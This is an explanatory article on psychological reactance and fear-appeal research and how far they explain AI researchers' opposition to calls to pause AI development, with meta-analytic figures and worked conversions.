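# Psychological reactance to calls to pause or stop AI development

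## What is reactance, and when does opposition to an AI pause count as reactance?

Psychological reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that a person believes someone has threatened or taken away. The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. According to *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015), he wanted to know why children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told and why propaganda often fails to persuade. Many later experiments concern health messages, such as warnings about alcohol or appeals for vaccination. Since 2023, campaigners, scientists and legislators have called for AI development to pause, slow down or end, which would restrict the work of the researchers, engineers and executives who develop advanced AI systems ("AI builders" for short). If Brehm's theory holds for AI builders, a demand to stop work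 may make them more determined to continue.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, looked back on the public debate about AI risk in 2023 and 2024. He thought that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent, and that they used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He wrote that a backlash was inevitable. He could be describing reactance or, equally, people rejecting bad arguments, and the evidence about AI builders means little until we can tell the two apart.

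### Brehm's four elements

*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), a handbook chapter on reactance theory, sets out the theory's four parts in order: a freedom, a threat to that freedom or its elimination, the arousal of reactance, and restoration of the freedom. Suppose a researcher at an AI company trains large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and reads in an open letter that she and her colleagues must stop.

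In Brehm's sense, a freedom is a belief that the researcher holds only if she knows about the freedom and feels able to act on it. It may concern what she does, feels or thinks, as Reynolds-Tylus (2019) explains in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*. The letter affects at least two of her freedoms, which are to train models and to decide for herself whether training them is dangerous. A student without access to the necessary computing hardware could read the same letter and feel that it affects only the freedom to form an opinion.

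Brehm distinguished threats to a freedom, which make it harder to exercise, from elimination, which makes it impossible to exercise. The open letter is a threat, since the researcher can still go to work tomorrow. A law that shut down her company's data centres would eliminate the freedom. Steindl and colleagues describe a 2012 finding by Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons that people talked themselves into accepting a restriction that was certain to take effect but reacted against one that might not. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) connects this finding to the idea, from Brehm's later work on effort, that people put most energy into regaining a freedom when doing so is hard but still possible, and little when it is hopeless. On that account, a pause that legislators are still debating should provoke more reactance in the researcher than one already in force.

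After the United States raised its drinking age from 18 to 21, a 1989 study found that college students below the new limit drank more. This well-known case is not a counterexample, because the law made alcohol harder to get but not impossible.

How much reactance the researcher feels depends on how important the freedom is to her and how severe the threat looks. It should also grow with the number of freedoms at stake, including those she expects to lose later. Hearing reasons for a restriction seems to delay reactance. In heart-rate studies that Steindl and colleagues review, participants imagined being barred from viewing a flat they might have wanted to rent. Their heart rates rose at once when the restriction seemed illegitimate, but only after a delay when they had heard reasons for it. A well-argued letter might therefore give her a little time to reflect before she reacts, though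 findings about an imagined flat viewing may not apply to a threat to someone's career.

The last element, restoration, is whatever the researcher does or thinks to get the freedom back. She can restore it directly by doing the forbidden thing, such as starting the next training run anyway, perhaps sooner than she had planned. Indirectly, she may come to like her work more, decide that the people who wrote the letter are cranks, deny that the danger exists, take pleasure in watching a rival laboratory carry on, or put her energy into a related project that nobody has objected to. If every attempt fails, she may give up and feel defeated, a state that Rosenberg and colleagues compare to learned helplessness.

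### How psychologists measure it

Brehm thought reactance could not be measured directly and called it a hypothetical variable, to be inferred from its effects. For decades researchers inferred it this way, and according to Reynolds-Tylus, it became too common to attribute the failure of a persuasive message to reactance. Observers of the AI debate can easily make the same mistake when a call for a pause fails to persuade people.

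James Dillard and Lijiang Shen changed the practice in 2005 with two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking. Participants read a message that was either more or less threatening to their freedom. They then rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated it had made them, and wrote down whatever had gone through their minds as they read. Trained coders discarded the irrelevant thoughts and the mere expressions of feeling, then sorted the rest into supportive, neutral and negative. Dillard and Shen could now ask what reactance consists of. They compared four statistical models:

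- reactance is negative thinking alone;
- it is anger alone;
- it is both, and each has its own separate effect on persuasion;
- it is both, so closely bound together that nobody can separate their effects.

The last of these, the "intertwined" model, fitted the data best on both topics, and anger and negative thoughts contributed about equally. Rains and Turner later tested a fifth model, in which anger comes first and produces the negative thoughts, but the intertwined model still fitted better. A 2013 meta-analysis by Rains, which covered 20 studies and 4,942 people, also supported the intertwined model. Since then, researchers have usually treated state reactance, or reactance at a given moment, as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts.

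A message can provoke anger and negative thoughts for reasons unrelated to freedom, such as grammatical errors or a poor choice of font, two examples Reynolds-Tylus mentions. To identify reactance, researchers therefore also measure freedom threat, the perception that someone is trying to limit one's choices, with items such as "The message tried to make a decision for me". They then check that this perception precedes the anger and negative thoughts.

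This check matters a good deal for AI builders. If the researcher reads a letter demanding a six-month pause and writes "six months is too short to make anything safer", a coder will count a negative thought, even if she reached that view calmly after a year's work on the question. Expert readers have more objections available than students reading about floss, so the thought-listing half of the measure will tend to overstate their reactance unless freedom threat and anger rise too. Schumpe and Leander raise a more basic doubt. The standard measure registers feelings and thoughts, but in their view it is still largely an assumption that these come with an urge to regain a freedom.

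The evidence is stronger for the order of events, in which people first perceive a threat to their freedom and then feel reactance. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) tested this sequence against its logical alternatives in a web experiment with 955 participants, and the data strongly favoured it. When prospective advisers thought a person's problem had causes within that person's control, they saw a vague request for help as a greater threat to their own freedom, felt more reactance and gave worse advice. Being asked for advice is a much smaller imposition than being told to give up one's work, so the experiment does not indicate how strongly an AI builder would react. It does show that reactance can lead to poorer work instead of open refusal, and a builder could likewise go along with a request but do it badly.

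Some psychologists also treat reactance as a trait, a standing tendency to see situations as threats to one's freedom. The most common questionnaire, the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, has 14 items, including "I find contradicting others stimulating". Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Soveri and others in which participants read that COVID-19 vaccination was either mandatory or voluntary. The mandatory version produced more state reactance, but only among people who scored high on the trait. The trait is contested because Hong scores do not correlate consistently with responses to threatening messages, and critics suspect that such scales may measure little more than general emotion. "AI builders hate being told what to do" is a claim about the trait, while "that letter made them angry" is a claim about a state, and evidence for one does not establish the other.

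### Less persuasion, no persuasion and a boomerang

People who say that a forceful demand "backfired" may mean different things. Suppose support for a pause among a laboratory's staff averages 30 on a 100-point scale, and a mildly worded letter would raise it to 40. If a forceful letter raises support to 35, it has still persuaded people, though less than the mild one would have. If support stays at 30, the letter has had no effect. Only a drop below 30, say to 22, is a boomerang effect, which is movement in the direction opposite to the one the message urged. An experimenter who compares only the two letters, without a group that reads neither or a measurement taken beforehand, will find the forceful letter less persuasive in all three cases and won't be able to tell which one occurred.

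*Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom* (Sensenig and Brehm, 1968) did measure attitudes beforehand, and it found a real boomerang effect, meaning that attitudes moved away from the position being urged. The participants were 99 women taking introductory psychology at Duke University, and the analysis included 90 of them. The students came in pairs but were put in separate rooms. Each expected to write a short essay on the same side of an issue as her partner, and was told that the partner would choose the side. She then received a note about whether federal aid to church-run schools should end, which the experimenters had written but presented as her partner's. The note always assigned her the side she already favoured. In the control group it read "I'd prefer to agree with this if it's all right with you", or the same with "disagree". The other students received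 a command, such as "I've decided we will both agree with this." Some of them believed that this would be the only such note, while the rest expected one before each of five essays.

On a 31-point scale, students who got the deferential note moved 1.37 points further towards their own side. Those who got a single command to defend that side moved 0.27 points away from it, which did not differ significantly from the control group. Expecting five commands made students move 4.17 points away, and 63% of them shifted in that direction, compared with 30% of the control group.

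The students had only a short essay at stake, so the experiment shows that a boomerang can happen, but not how often it would among professionals whose careers were at stake. Even among the students, it happened only when a command implied further commands. Sensenig and Brehm thought that reactance usually weakens a message without reversing it, because good information, an expert source or an unimportant issue all counteract it. The finding about implied commands applies directly to AI, because a builder who sees a six-month pause as the first of many restrictions faces a larger threat than the six months alone.

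### Telling reactance from other reasons to object

LMU Munich's *Mapping & Measuring Psychological Reactance* describes reactance theory as the "go-to explanation for backlash behavior" in the communication sciences. But *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a 2015 review, lists reluctance to change and concern about deception alongside threats to freedom as reasons people resist. An AI builder who suspects that a pause letter is a rival's attempt to catch up is worried about deception. Gentler language would do little to reassure him and might make him more suspicious.

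The best single test for reactance is to change the wording of a demand while keeping its content the same. A researcher could send one group of AI builders a letter saying that laboratories "must" stop training and "have no alternative", and send another group a letter with the same facts, proposed pause and signatories that asks them to consider stopping. Someone who opposes the pause because she thinks it is useless or would cost her money has the same reasons either way. If the commanding letter produces more opposition, along with more anger and a stronger feeling that one's freedom is threatened, reactance is the likely explanation. Researchers have run this kind of comparison many times with other messages, and *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) reports a modest average effect.

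A difference in opposition between the two letters may not be reactance, because wording also conveys information. "Must" may suggest that a law is coming, or that the writers are surer than their evidence allows, and a reader can reasonably respond to either. The comparison therefore has to include the measure of freedom threat. A negative result is less informative than a positive one, because reactance theorists hold that any attempt at persuasion, even a polite request, threatens freedom to some degree. If both letters produce the same opposition, that would rule out tone as the cause, but the demand itself may have aroused reactance that no phrasing could remove.

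Other signs help to separate particular causes.

Reasoned disagreement depends on what is proposed and the evidence for it, so it should weaken when either changes, whatever the tone. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published its pause letter in 2023, critics accused it of putting imagined apocalyptic scenarios ahead of present problems such as racist or sexist bias, as Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. A more courteous letter with the same priorities would have drawn the same complaint.

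Opposition based on financial interest should be strongest among people whose pay depends on the next model, and should weaken if someone compensates them. It should also weaken if the pause binds competitors too, because much of the financial loss from stopping comes from falling behind them. Reactance gives builders no such reason to prefer a pause that covers everyone, since they lose the same freedom either way.

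Dissonance reduction is harder to separate from reactance. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with one another or with one's conduct, and Brehm's theory of reactance grew out of research on it. The two theories make opposite predictions about how people see something they have been denied. The encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory* says that dissonance theory suggests "sour grapes", where people decide they never much wanted the thing, whereas reactance makes it more attractive. A researcher who loses her training run and concludes that it was a dull project is reducing dissonance. But dissonance can also produce opposition. A person who thinks of himself as decent and reads that his work endangers the world can ease the discomfort by deciding that the danger is imaginary, and a person restoring a threatened freedom may well decide the same. An experimenter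 could tell the two apart by describing the danger without asking people to change anything. Dissonance should still appear, because the accusation is enough to cause it, but reactance should be much weaker, because nobody has tried to restrict anything.

The timing of opposition is poor evidence of reactance. Opposition often grows just after a call to stop or slow AI development gains attention. This may be a reaction to pressure, but people who already disagreed also have more reason to speak up then. An engineer who has long thought the case for a pause is mistaken has little reason to write against it while only a few enthusiasts are discussing it, and a strong reason once legislators begin to quote it.

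These tests give a mixed result for Amodei's account of the backlash. The complaint about off-putting language concerns wording and may reflect reactance, while the complaint that people demanded extreme action without enough evidence concerns content. Because he presents them together, we can't tell from his account how much of the backlash would have occurred if the same demands had been made in plainer language.

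### Why a motive does not settle the argument

Even if an experiment showed that the researcher's opposition was partly reactance, her objection that six months is too short to make anything safer would be just as strong. Whether it is true depends on what laboratories could do in six months, not on her irritation. She may even have noticed the flaw because she was irritated and went looking for one.

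Campaigners' warnings could also be correct even if the way they sound puts builders off. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Amodei's use of the word "doomerism" for a style of argument Amodei disliked, calling it "a slur or at minimum an ad hominem attack". Mowshowitz read Amodei as blaming the backlash on people for being too pessimistic, or for sounding religious or like science fiction.

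A person's motives matter when readers rely on that person's opinion without knowing the reasons behind it. If a survey finds that most AI builders oppose a pause, readers may take the figure as expert evidence that a pause is a bad idea. Proof that the survey's wording had provoked much of that opposition would be a good reason to give the figure less weight, but not to ignore a builder who explains what is wrong with the proposal.

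## How much does forceful wording weaken a message?

To measure the effect of forceful wording, psychologists write a commanding and a suggestive version of the same message and show each to a randomly assigned group of people. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (Richards, Curcio and Hall, 2025) reports an experiment run in April 2021 with 190 people in the United States who were not yet fully vaccinated against COVID-19. Each participant saw what looked like a Twitter post from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The suggestive version read "Please choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine when you are eligible", and the commanding version read "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as you are eligible!" The experimenters added a joke to some posts to test whether humour would soften the command.

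Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how much the message threatened their freedom, their anger and negative thoughts, and how good or bad they considered the vaccines. Many other experiments measure whether people intend to do what the message recommends. The command averaged 3.97 on freedom threat, clearly higher than the polite request's 3.09 but only about the middle of the scale.

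In the statistical model that Richards and colleagues used, commanding wording had a smaller effect on people's opinion of the vaccines than on freedom threat. It raised freedom threat by 0.94 points. Each additional point of freedom threat was associated with 0.47 units more reactance (a unit is roughly one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely scores spread), and each unit of reactance was associated with a vaccine rating 0.54 points lower. Multiplying the three numbers gives a drop of about 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, on which the average rating was 5.98.

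Every participant saw a post, so the experiment could not reveal a boomerang effect. Most participants were young, with an average age of 24. The post asked them for an afternoon at a clinic, which is much less than an AI builder would give up by no longer training models.

Some experimenters choose harsher words than a campaign would. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* criticizes an earlier organ donation experiment for this. The forceful message in that experiment began "Stop the denial!" and then described what "a reasonable person" would do. Results from wording like that will overstate the harm done by an ordinary "must".

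### The average across experiments

*Message effects on psychological reactance*, a set of meta-analyses by Li Zixi and Jingyuan Jolie Shi, pooled 146 results from 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. Li and Shi expressed each result as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one perfectly predicts the other. Forceful wording caused more anger (r = .21) and more negative thoughts (r = .17) than milder wording. Anger (r = −.23) and negative thoughts (r = −.18) were in turn associated with less persuasion. Psychologists usually call correlations of this size small to moderate.

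Li and Shi also compared messages about what people gain by acting with messages about what they lose by not acting. The choice made no significant difference to anger (r = −.03) or negative thoughts (r = −.01). Each average combines only six results, and the individual experiments that Reynolds-Tylus reviews had conflicting results, so a difference may exist for some topics. Still, someone drafting a letter to AI builders has more reason to worry about the word "must" than about whether to describe a pause as gaining time or preventing disaster.

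*Ditch the directives*, an account of the research from Hong Kong Baptist University, where Li and Shi work, reports that the effect was larger for text than for richer formats such as video, and larger when the message concerned something people did repeatedly. Both conditions fit the AI case, since open letters are text and many AI builders train models every working day. The average effect may therefore somewhat understate their reaction, although the repeated behaviours in health research are habits, not professions.

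*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a second meta-analysis, covered 35 studies with 10,658 participants, and its results were broadly what reactance theory predicts. Forceful language was associated with a stronger sense of freedom threat, freedom threat with more reactance, and reactance with less persuasion. The last link was consistent but fairly weak. Karina Petrova's news article *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (2026) describes the methods but credits the research to the wrong authors.

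The results also varied between experiments by more than chance would explain. Ma and colleagues found that they depended on the type of sample and the participants' age and gender, so an average drawn from health experiments may not hold for AI engineers. The meta-analysis also covered only messages about people's own health and left out requests made for the benefit of others, such as organ donation. A request to pause AI development is made mostly for the benefit of others, so the closest comparisons are among the excluded studies.

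Petrova reports that the number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. The researchers counted commands such as "have to", absolute claims, exclamation marks and statements that the reader has no choice. A letter with one "must" might provoke as much reactance as a letter with six, depending on what the "must" refers to. This gives campaigners reason to doubt that deleting a few words will make a letter acceptable.

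A message can be specific without sounding like a threat. *An explication of the reactance processing model* varied how explicit its messages were separately from how much they threatened the reader's choice. Threatening language provoked reactance, but explicit language did not. If this holds for AI, a campaigner can name the exact models that should not be trained, and for how long, without increasing reactance. Vivid language did provoke reactance, which may matter more to people who write about human extinction. That result is less certain, because participants who themselves found the language vivid showed no more reactance than others, and in some cases less.

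Gentle wording will not remove every source of anger. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021) pooled eight results on anger and found that messages designed to make people feel guilty raised it (r = .24) about as much as forceful wording does. A letter telling AI builders that their work endangers everyone could anger them even if it only asked them to "consider" stopping.

### How many people would forceful wording lose?

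Correlations are hard to picture, so it helps to turn them into numbers of people. Forceful wording raises anger by .21, and anger goes with persuasion at −.23. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that passes through anger:

$$0.21 \times (-0.23) \approx -0.048$$

If 100 people read a suggestive version of a letter, 100 others read a commanding version, and half of all 200 are persuaded, a correlation of −.048 means a gap of 4.8 percentage points between the groups. About 52 of those who read the suggestive version would be persuaded, compared with about 48 of those who read the commanding one.

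The figure for negative thoughts is smaller, .17 × −.18, or about −.031. Adding it to the figure for anger would count much of the same reaction twice, because people angry at a message also tend to think badly of it. Even then, the result would be only about 54 against 46.

The true number could be larger or smaller, because the calculation rests on assumptions. Experimenters randomly assigned who read the forceful message, so the wording did cause the extra anger, but they did not randomly assign who became angry. A reader who already thinks vaccination is foolish will probably be both angrier and harder to persuade, and the correlation of −.23 includes such readers. The same would be true of an AI developer already convinced that a pause is useless. To that extent, the calculation overstates the effect of anger by including opposition that was there beforehand.

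It also leaves out the other effects of forceful wording. Some readers may find a letter that uses "must" more convincing, while others may decide the writers are arrogant and stop trusting them. These effects could cancel the loss of four people in a hundred or add to it.

The strength of the link between reactance and persuasion varies. In *When Visual Communication Backfires*, an experiment on images, it ranged from −.21 to −.52 depending on the kind of image, although the experiment measured persuasion by how effective people judged the message to be. Combining the strongest of those links with Li and Shi's overall figure of .20 for the effect of forceful wording on reactance gives about 55 against 45. If forceful wording also provoked twice as much reactance in AI builders as in the average participant, the gap would widen to about 60 against 40. No experiment has shown this, but the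 example gives an idea of how different AI builders would have to be for tone alone to decide whether a campaign succeeds.

The loss from forceful wording, four people in a hundred, could be as large as the entire gain from a message about scientific consensus. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, pooled 20 experiments in which 19,200 Americans either did or did not read that climate scientists agree about global warming. The message moved attitudes by 0.09 standard deviations in the intended direction. Converted in the same way, that is about 52 people against 48. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different topics, but it suggests that tone is worth some care even though its effect is small.

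### Being told not to do something

Most health messages ask people to do something, such as get vaccinated or use sunscreen. A call to stop or slow AI development is a proscription, meaning that it asks people not to do something. Three British psychologists tested whether this difference matters in five experiments published in 2021, with a total of 550 participants. In the first, participants imagined a doctor telling them either that they should spend less than 45 hours a week on the internet or that they should not spend more than 45. The limit was the same, but the "should not" version provoked more reactance.

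The table gives average reactance on a seven-point scale in four of the five experiments.

| What the advice concerned | Participants | "Should" | "Should not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet use | 71 | 3.63 | 4.37 |
| Drinking | 38 | 3.27 | 4.18 |
| A health habit that the participant named | 83 | 3.11 | 4.47 |
| Red meat, without self-affirmation | 247 in both red meat groups | 3.35 | 3.91 |
| Red meat, after self-affirmation | (included above) | 3.87 | 3.45 |

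The remaining experiment was also about drinking, but it measured how likely 111 psychology students were to follow the advice. They were less likely to follow a "should not" than a "should", and the gap was wider when the advice came from a doctor (2.92 against 3.46 on a seven-point scale) than from a relative (3.14 against 3.41). The psychologists think this is because a doctor has more authority and so seems more able to restrict people. By that reasoning, an AI builder might resent "do not train this model" more from a government than from a colleague. *Receptive to an authoritative voice* points out that other researchers have not always found that a more credible source provokes more resistance.

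In two of the experiments, participants also rated how fair, legitimate and reasonable the advice seemed. They rated advice phrased as "should not" less legitimate, and once the psychologists took this into account, the wording no longer made a significant difference to reactance. People seem to have resented being told not to do something largely because they thought the doctor had less right to tell them.

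In the experiment with the largest effect, participants named a health habit that they should or should not have, then imagined a doctor telling them "to carry out the action" they had named. Some of those asked for a bad habit named smoking or taking drugs. Read literally, the instructions had a doctor telling them to do these things, which would seem illegitimate to almost anyone. The drinking experiment in the table had only 38 students, and it assigned whole classes to one version or the other instead of assigning people at random. The internet and red meat experiments are therefore better evidence for an effect of "should not", but the effect was smaller in them.

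The red meat experiment also tested self-affirmation, which means thinking about something one values before reading an unwelcome message. Some participants chose their most important value, wrote down three reasons it mattered to them, and described a time they had acted on it. Among them, "should not" no longer provoked significantly more reactance than "should". The usual explanation is that people who have just been reminded of their own worth have less need to defend it. The result suggests that part of the reaction comes from feeling judged, although it would be awkward to ask AI builders to do this exercise before they read an open letter.

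*Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* also links reactance to messages that describe something to avoid instead of something to achieve. In a 2016 field experiment by Bergquist and Nilsson, people were more likely to notice signs telling them not to leave the lights on than signs telling them to turn the lights off, but found the "do not" signs more demanding. The word "stop" in a campaign may draw attention and annoy people for the same reason.

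Campaigners can sometimes tell AI builders what to do instead of what not to do, without changing what they ask for. "Keep new models below this level of computing power" sets the same limit as "do not train models above this level of computing power", and the British experiments suggest that builders would resent the first wording slightly less. A demand to end all training is harder to rephrase, because there is no permitted amount to recommend. Campaigners could advise builders to spend the time on safety research, but if builders could also carry on training, this would no longer be a call to stop.

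How much of this applies to AI builders is uncertain. Most of the participants were women, many were psychology students, and the advice came from a doctor or a relative and mainly concerned the participants' own health. The psychologists suggest that people may accept a "should not" more readily when the behaviour could cause immediate harm. An AI builder who believes the next model could kill people might then see even a blunt demand to stop as legitimate. A colleague who thinks that danger is imaginary would not have this reason to accept it, and the wording of the letter would do little to settle their disagreement about the danger.

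### How often does a message have the opposite effect?

The averages for forceful wording compare a forceful message with a milder one, not with no message, so they can't show how often a message moves people away from what it recommends. According to the published summary of Li and Shi's results, forceful language makes people angrier, and angrier people are less persuaded. The summary doesn't support the stronger claim, announced by Hong Kong Baptist University, that forceful language drives people to do "the exact opposite of what is requested".

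The climate research did compare a message with no message. Earlier experiments had found that hearing about the scientific consensus provoked reactance in some conservatives, and one had linked this reactance to lower support for climate policy. But a message can lose some support through reactance and still gain more by informing people. Rode and colleagues found that, in total, conservatives moved 0.06 standard deviations towards the message and liberals 0.11. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The effect on conservatives was only borderline significant, so the message may have had no effect on them, but there was no sign that it had backfired. These messages stated a fact without ordering anyone to give anything up, so they are a milder test than a demand to stop work.

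Boomerang effects do occur in individual experiments, often ones designed to look for them. Bessarabova (2010) included control groups and found that a highly threatening message moved both attitudes and intentions away from what it advocated. Allen, Levine and Kim (2017), in *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang*, chose a topic on which they could observe a boomerang after their earlier experiment had mostly produced ordinary resistance. In an earlier study by the psychologists who ran the "should not" experiments, heavy drinkers who read that they should not drink above the recommended limits drank more over the following week than those who read that they should stay within the limits. That study did not measure reactance, so something else may have caused the difference.

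Nobody can turn these findings into a percentage, because researchers choose topics and wordings for different reasons and many experiments lack a no-message control group. So far, forceful messages have usually persuaded people less and only occasionally pushed them the other way. But the conditions under which this reversal occurs may be fairly common among AI builders. Zhao and Fink (2020), in *Proattitudinal versus counterattitudinal messages*, tested 458 people and found that a message people already agreed with persuaded them further, while one they disagreed with moved their beliefs in the opposite direction. Calls for a pause are messages of the second kind for builders who oppose one.

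Zhao and Fink attributed the boomerang to reactance, but *Testing a Dual Path Framework of the Boomerang Effect*, a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiment, gives a more complicated account. Among people who disagreed with the message, the boomerang appeared in those who already held strong beliefs and in those who read a poor argument. Thinking of counterarguments explained the effect of a poor argument better than anger did, and feeling that one's freedom to hold an opinion was under threat did not predict a boomerang. If AI builders respond in the same way, a weak case for a pause could harden their opposition more than a rude one.

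## Do frightening warnings work better when they show what can be done?

Most calls to stop or slow AI development describe a danger, often human extinction, as well as making a demand. The danger may upset readers however politely the demand is phrased. Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a danger to move people to a recommended action. They have tested fear appeals since the 1950s, mainly on health topics such as smoking and HIV, and have found that frightening people usually makes a message somewhat more persuasive. They still dispute what happens when people are frightened but can't see anything useful to do, which may be the position of many AI builders.

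### From threat to action

The communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why a warning moves one person to act and leads another to dismiss it. Earlier theorists had explained parts of this. According to *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), a shortened French version of Witte's meta-analysis with Mike Allen, Leventhal distinguished controlling a danger from controlling one's fear of it in 1970, but could not say what triggers either. Rogers's protection motivation theory explained when fear appeals succeed but not how they fail.

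Suppose a man reads a leaflet about skin cancer that recommends sunscreen. In Witte's model, he goes through these steps:

1. He appraises the threat. He considers how bad skin cancer would be (severity) and how likely he is to get it (susceptibility). If it seems minor or unlikely, he loses interest and the process ends.
2. If the threat seems serious and likely, he becomes afraid, and the fear makes him appraise efficacy. He asks himself whether sunscreen would protect him (response efficacy) and whether he could keep using it (self-efficacy). If the leaflet doesn't tell him, he relies on what he already believes.
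3. If he answers yes to both questions, he acts against the danger and buys sunscreen, which Witte calls danger control. If he answers no to either, he turns to fear control, which means reducing the fear without reducing the danger. He may deny that he is at risk or avoid thinking about cancer.

Allen and Witte describe severity and susceptibility as adding together, and the two kinds of efficacy likewise, while threat and efficacy multiply. In symbols:

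$$\text{danger control} \propto (\text{severity} + \text{susceptibility}) \times (\text{response efficacy} + \text{self-efficacy})$$

Other researchers also multiply the terms inside the brackets. Roberto, Zhou and Lu, in *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy on College Students' Social Distancing*, argue that nobody has reason to guard against a terrible outcome that can't happen, or to take an easy precaution that doesn't work. If an AI builder rates the severity of extinction at 10 out of 10 and its likelihood at 1, adding gives a threat of 11 out of 20, but multiplying gives 10 out of 100. If multiplying is right, a more vivid description of extinction will have little effect on someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible.

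### Fear control and reactance

People controlling their fear are trying not to feel afraid, while people showing reactance want to protect a freedom. An AI builder who mutes news about AI risk because it keeps her awake is controlling her fear. A colleague who isn't afraid, but starts a training run early because he resents being told what to do, is showing reactance. Either of them might tell a pollster that the danger is exaggerated.

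A campaigner would need to respond differently to the frightened builder and the angry one. Offering a workable way to reduce the danger should help the frightened builder, but it may only show the angry one more clearly what he would lose. If the campaigner dropped the demand and kept the warning, the angry builder should calm down, but the frightened one might feel worse because she would still have the danger to think about and no suggestion of what to do.

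The research literature often blurs fear control and reactance. The original English version of Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) lists "defensive avoidance or reactance" as examples of fear control. The French version illustrates reactance with the thought "They want to persuade me, I'm going to ignore them", which expresses resentment of pressure but no fear. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of messages about excessive drinking, describes fear control as working "through reactance". The overlap predates both theories. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach observed in 1953 that people made anxious by a message sometimes became aggressive towards whoever had delivered it.

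Questionnaires have the same problem. Researchers often measure fear control partly by "message derogation", which includes thinking that a warning is exaggerated or meant to manipulate people's feelings. People could think this out of fear as easily as out of reactance, so researchers need a separate measure of freedom threat to tell the two apart.

Reactance also doesn't always stop people from acting on a warning. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) cites a study of cigarette warning labels in four countries, in which smokers who showed stronger reactance were slightly more likely to try to quit. Perhaps smokers who were already worried reacted most strongly to the labels.

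### What the meta-analyses found

Witte and Allen combined the results of more than a hundred articles. Stronger fear appeals changed attitudes (r = .14), intentions (r = .11) and behaviour (r = .15) in the recommended direction. They also increased defensive responses (r = .20), and people who responded defensively were less likely to accept the message (r = −.18). Messages that inspired less confidence in the remedy produced more defensiveness. These results fit the model. However, when the remedy was weak, a strong threat still persuaded people more than a weak threat, although the model implies that strong fear without a remedy should lead to fear control. Witte and Allen found no significant interaction between threat and efficacy, and thought they might have had too few studies to detect one.

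Later researchers mostly report Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest analysis, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a less frightening one or with no message. The average effect was d = 0.29. Using the same conversion as for forceful wording, about 57 out of 100 people who saw the more frightening message were persuaded, compared with 43 out of 100 in the other group. This gain of about 14 people in a hundred is several times the loss of about four that might be expected from anger at forceful wording. If AI builders respond as these participants did, a campaigner who worries about putting people off has more reason to cut commands than the description of the danger.

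In the 21 samples that included at least three levels of fear, highly frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05). The estimate was very uncertain, but nothing suggests that making extinction as horrifying as possible would make a letter about AI more effective.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Outcomes | Effect of fear | Part played by efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
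| *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* | More than 100 articles | Attitudes, intentions, behaviour and defensive responses | r = .11 to .15 on persuasion, .20 on defensive responses | Higher efficacy helped, with no significant interaction with threat |
| Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication* | 6 studies | Behaviour | d = 0.31 when efficacy was high, no effect when it was low | d = 0.71 when threat was high, no effect when it was low |
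| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 127 articles | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour, averaged | d = 0.29 | d = 0.43 with an efficacy statement, 0.21 without |
| Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* | 84 manuscripts | Intentions and behaviour | d = 0.31 | Response efficacy: d = 0.35 with information, 0.18 without. Self-efficacy: 0.29 with, 0.31 without |

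Bigsby and Albarracín separated two kinds of information that earlier researchers had usually combined. A message can assure people that the remedy works, as when a leaflet on HIV explains that condoms prevent infection. It can also assure them that they are able to use the remedy, for example by describing how easy it is to choose a secure password. Fear appeals worked better when they assured people that the remedy works, but assuring people that they could use it made no difference. This finding is not fully independent of the one by Tannenbaum and colleagues, because both draw on many of the same experiments.

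The result for self-efficacy is also less certain than it seems, because only one of the 84 manuscripts described an experiment that varied self-efficacy information separately from response-efficacy information. In 19 comparisons where experimenters deliberately varied efficacy information, the effect was 0.73 for messages with only response-efficacy information and 0.81 for messages with both kinds, and the difference was not statistically significant.

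A 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and others, which Bigsby and Albarracín summarise, grouped attempts to change people's view of a risk by which beliefs had actually changed. The effect was 0.38 when only response efficacy (the belief that the recommended action works) rose, and 0.98 when self-efficacy (the belief that one can take that action) rose too. Not all of these attempts were fear appeals, but the difference suggests that people need to believe they can act, and that a sentence telling them so often fails to convince them.

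### Does fear without a remedy do any good?

Peters and colleagues found that threat had no effect on behaviour when efficacy was low. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals without an efficacy statement still worked, with an effect size of 0.21. The findings differ on whether such messages have no effect or a small useful one, but neither shows that they usually backfire.

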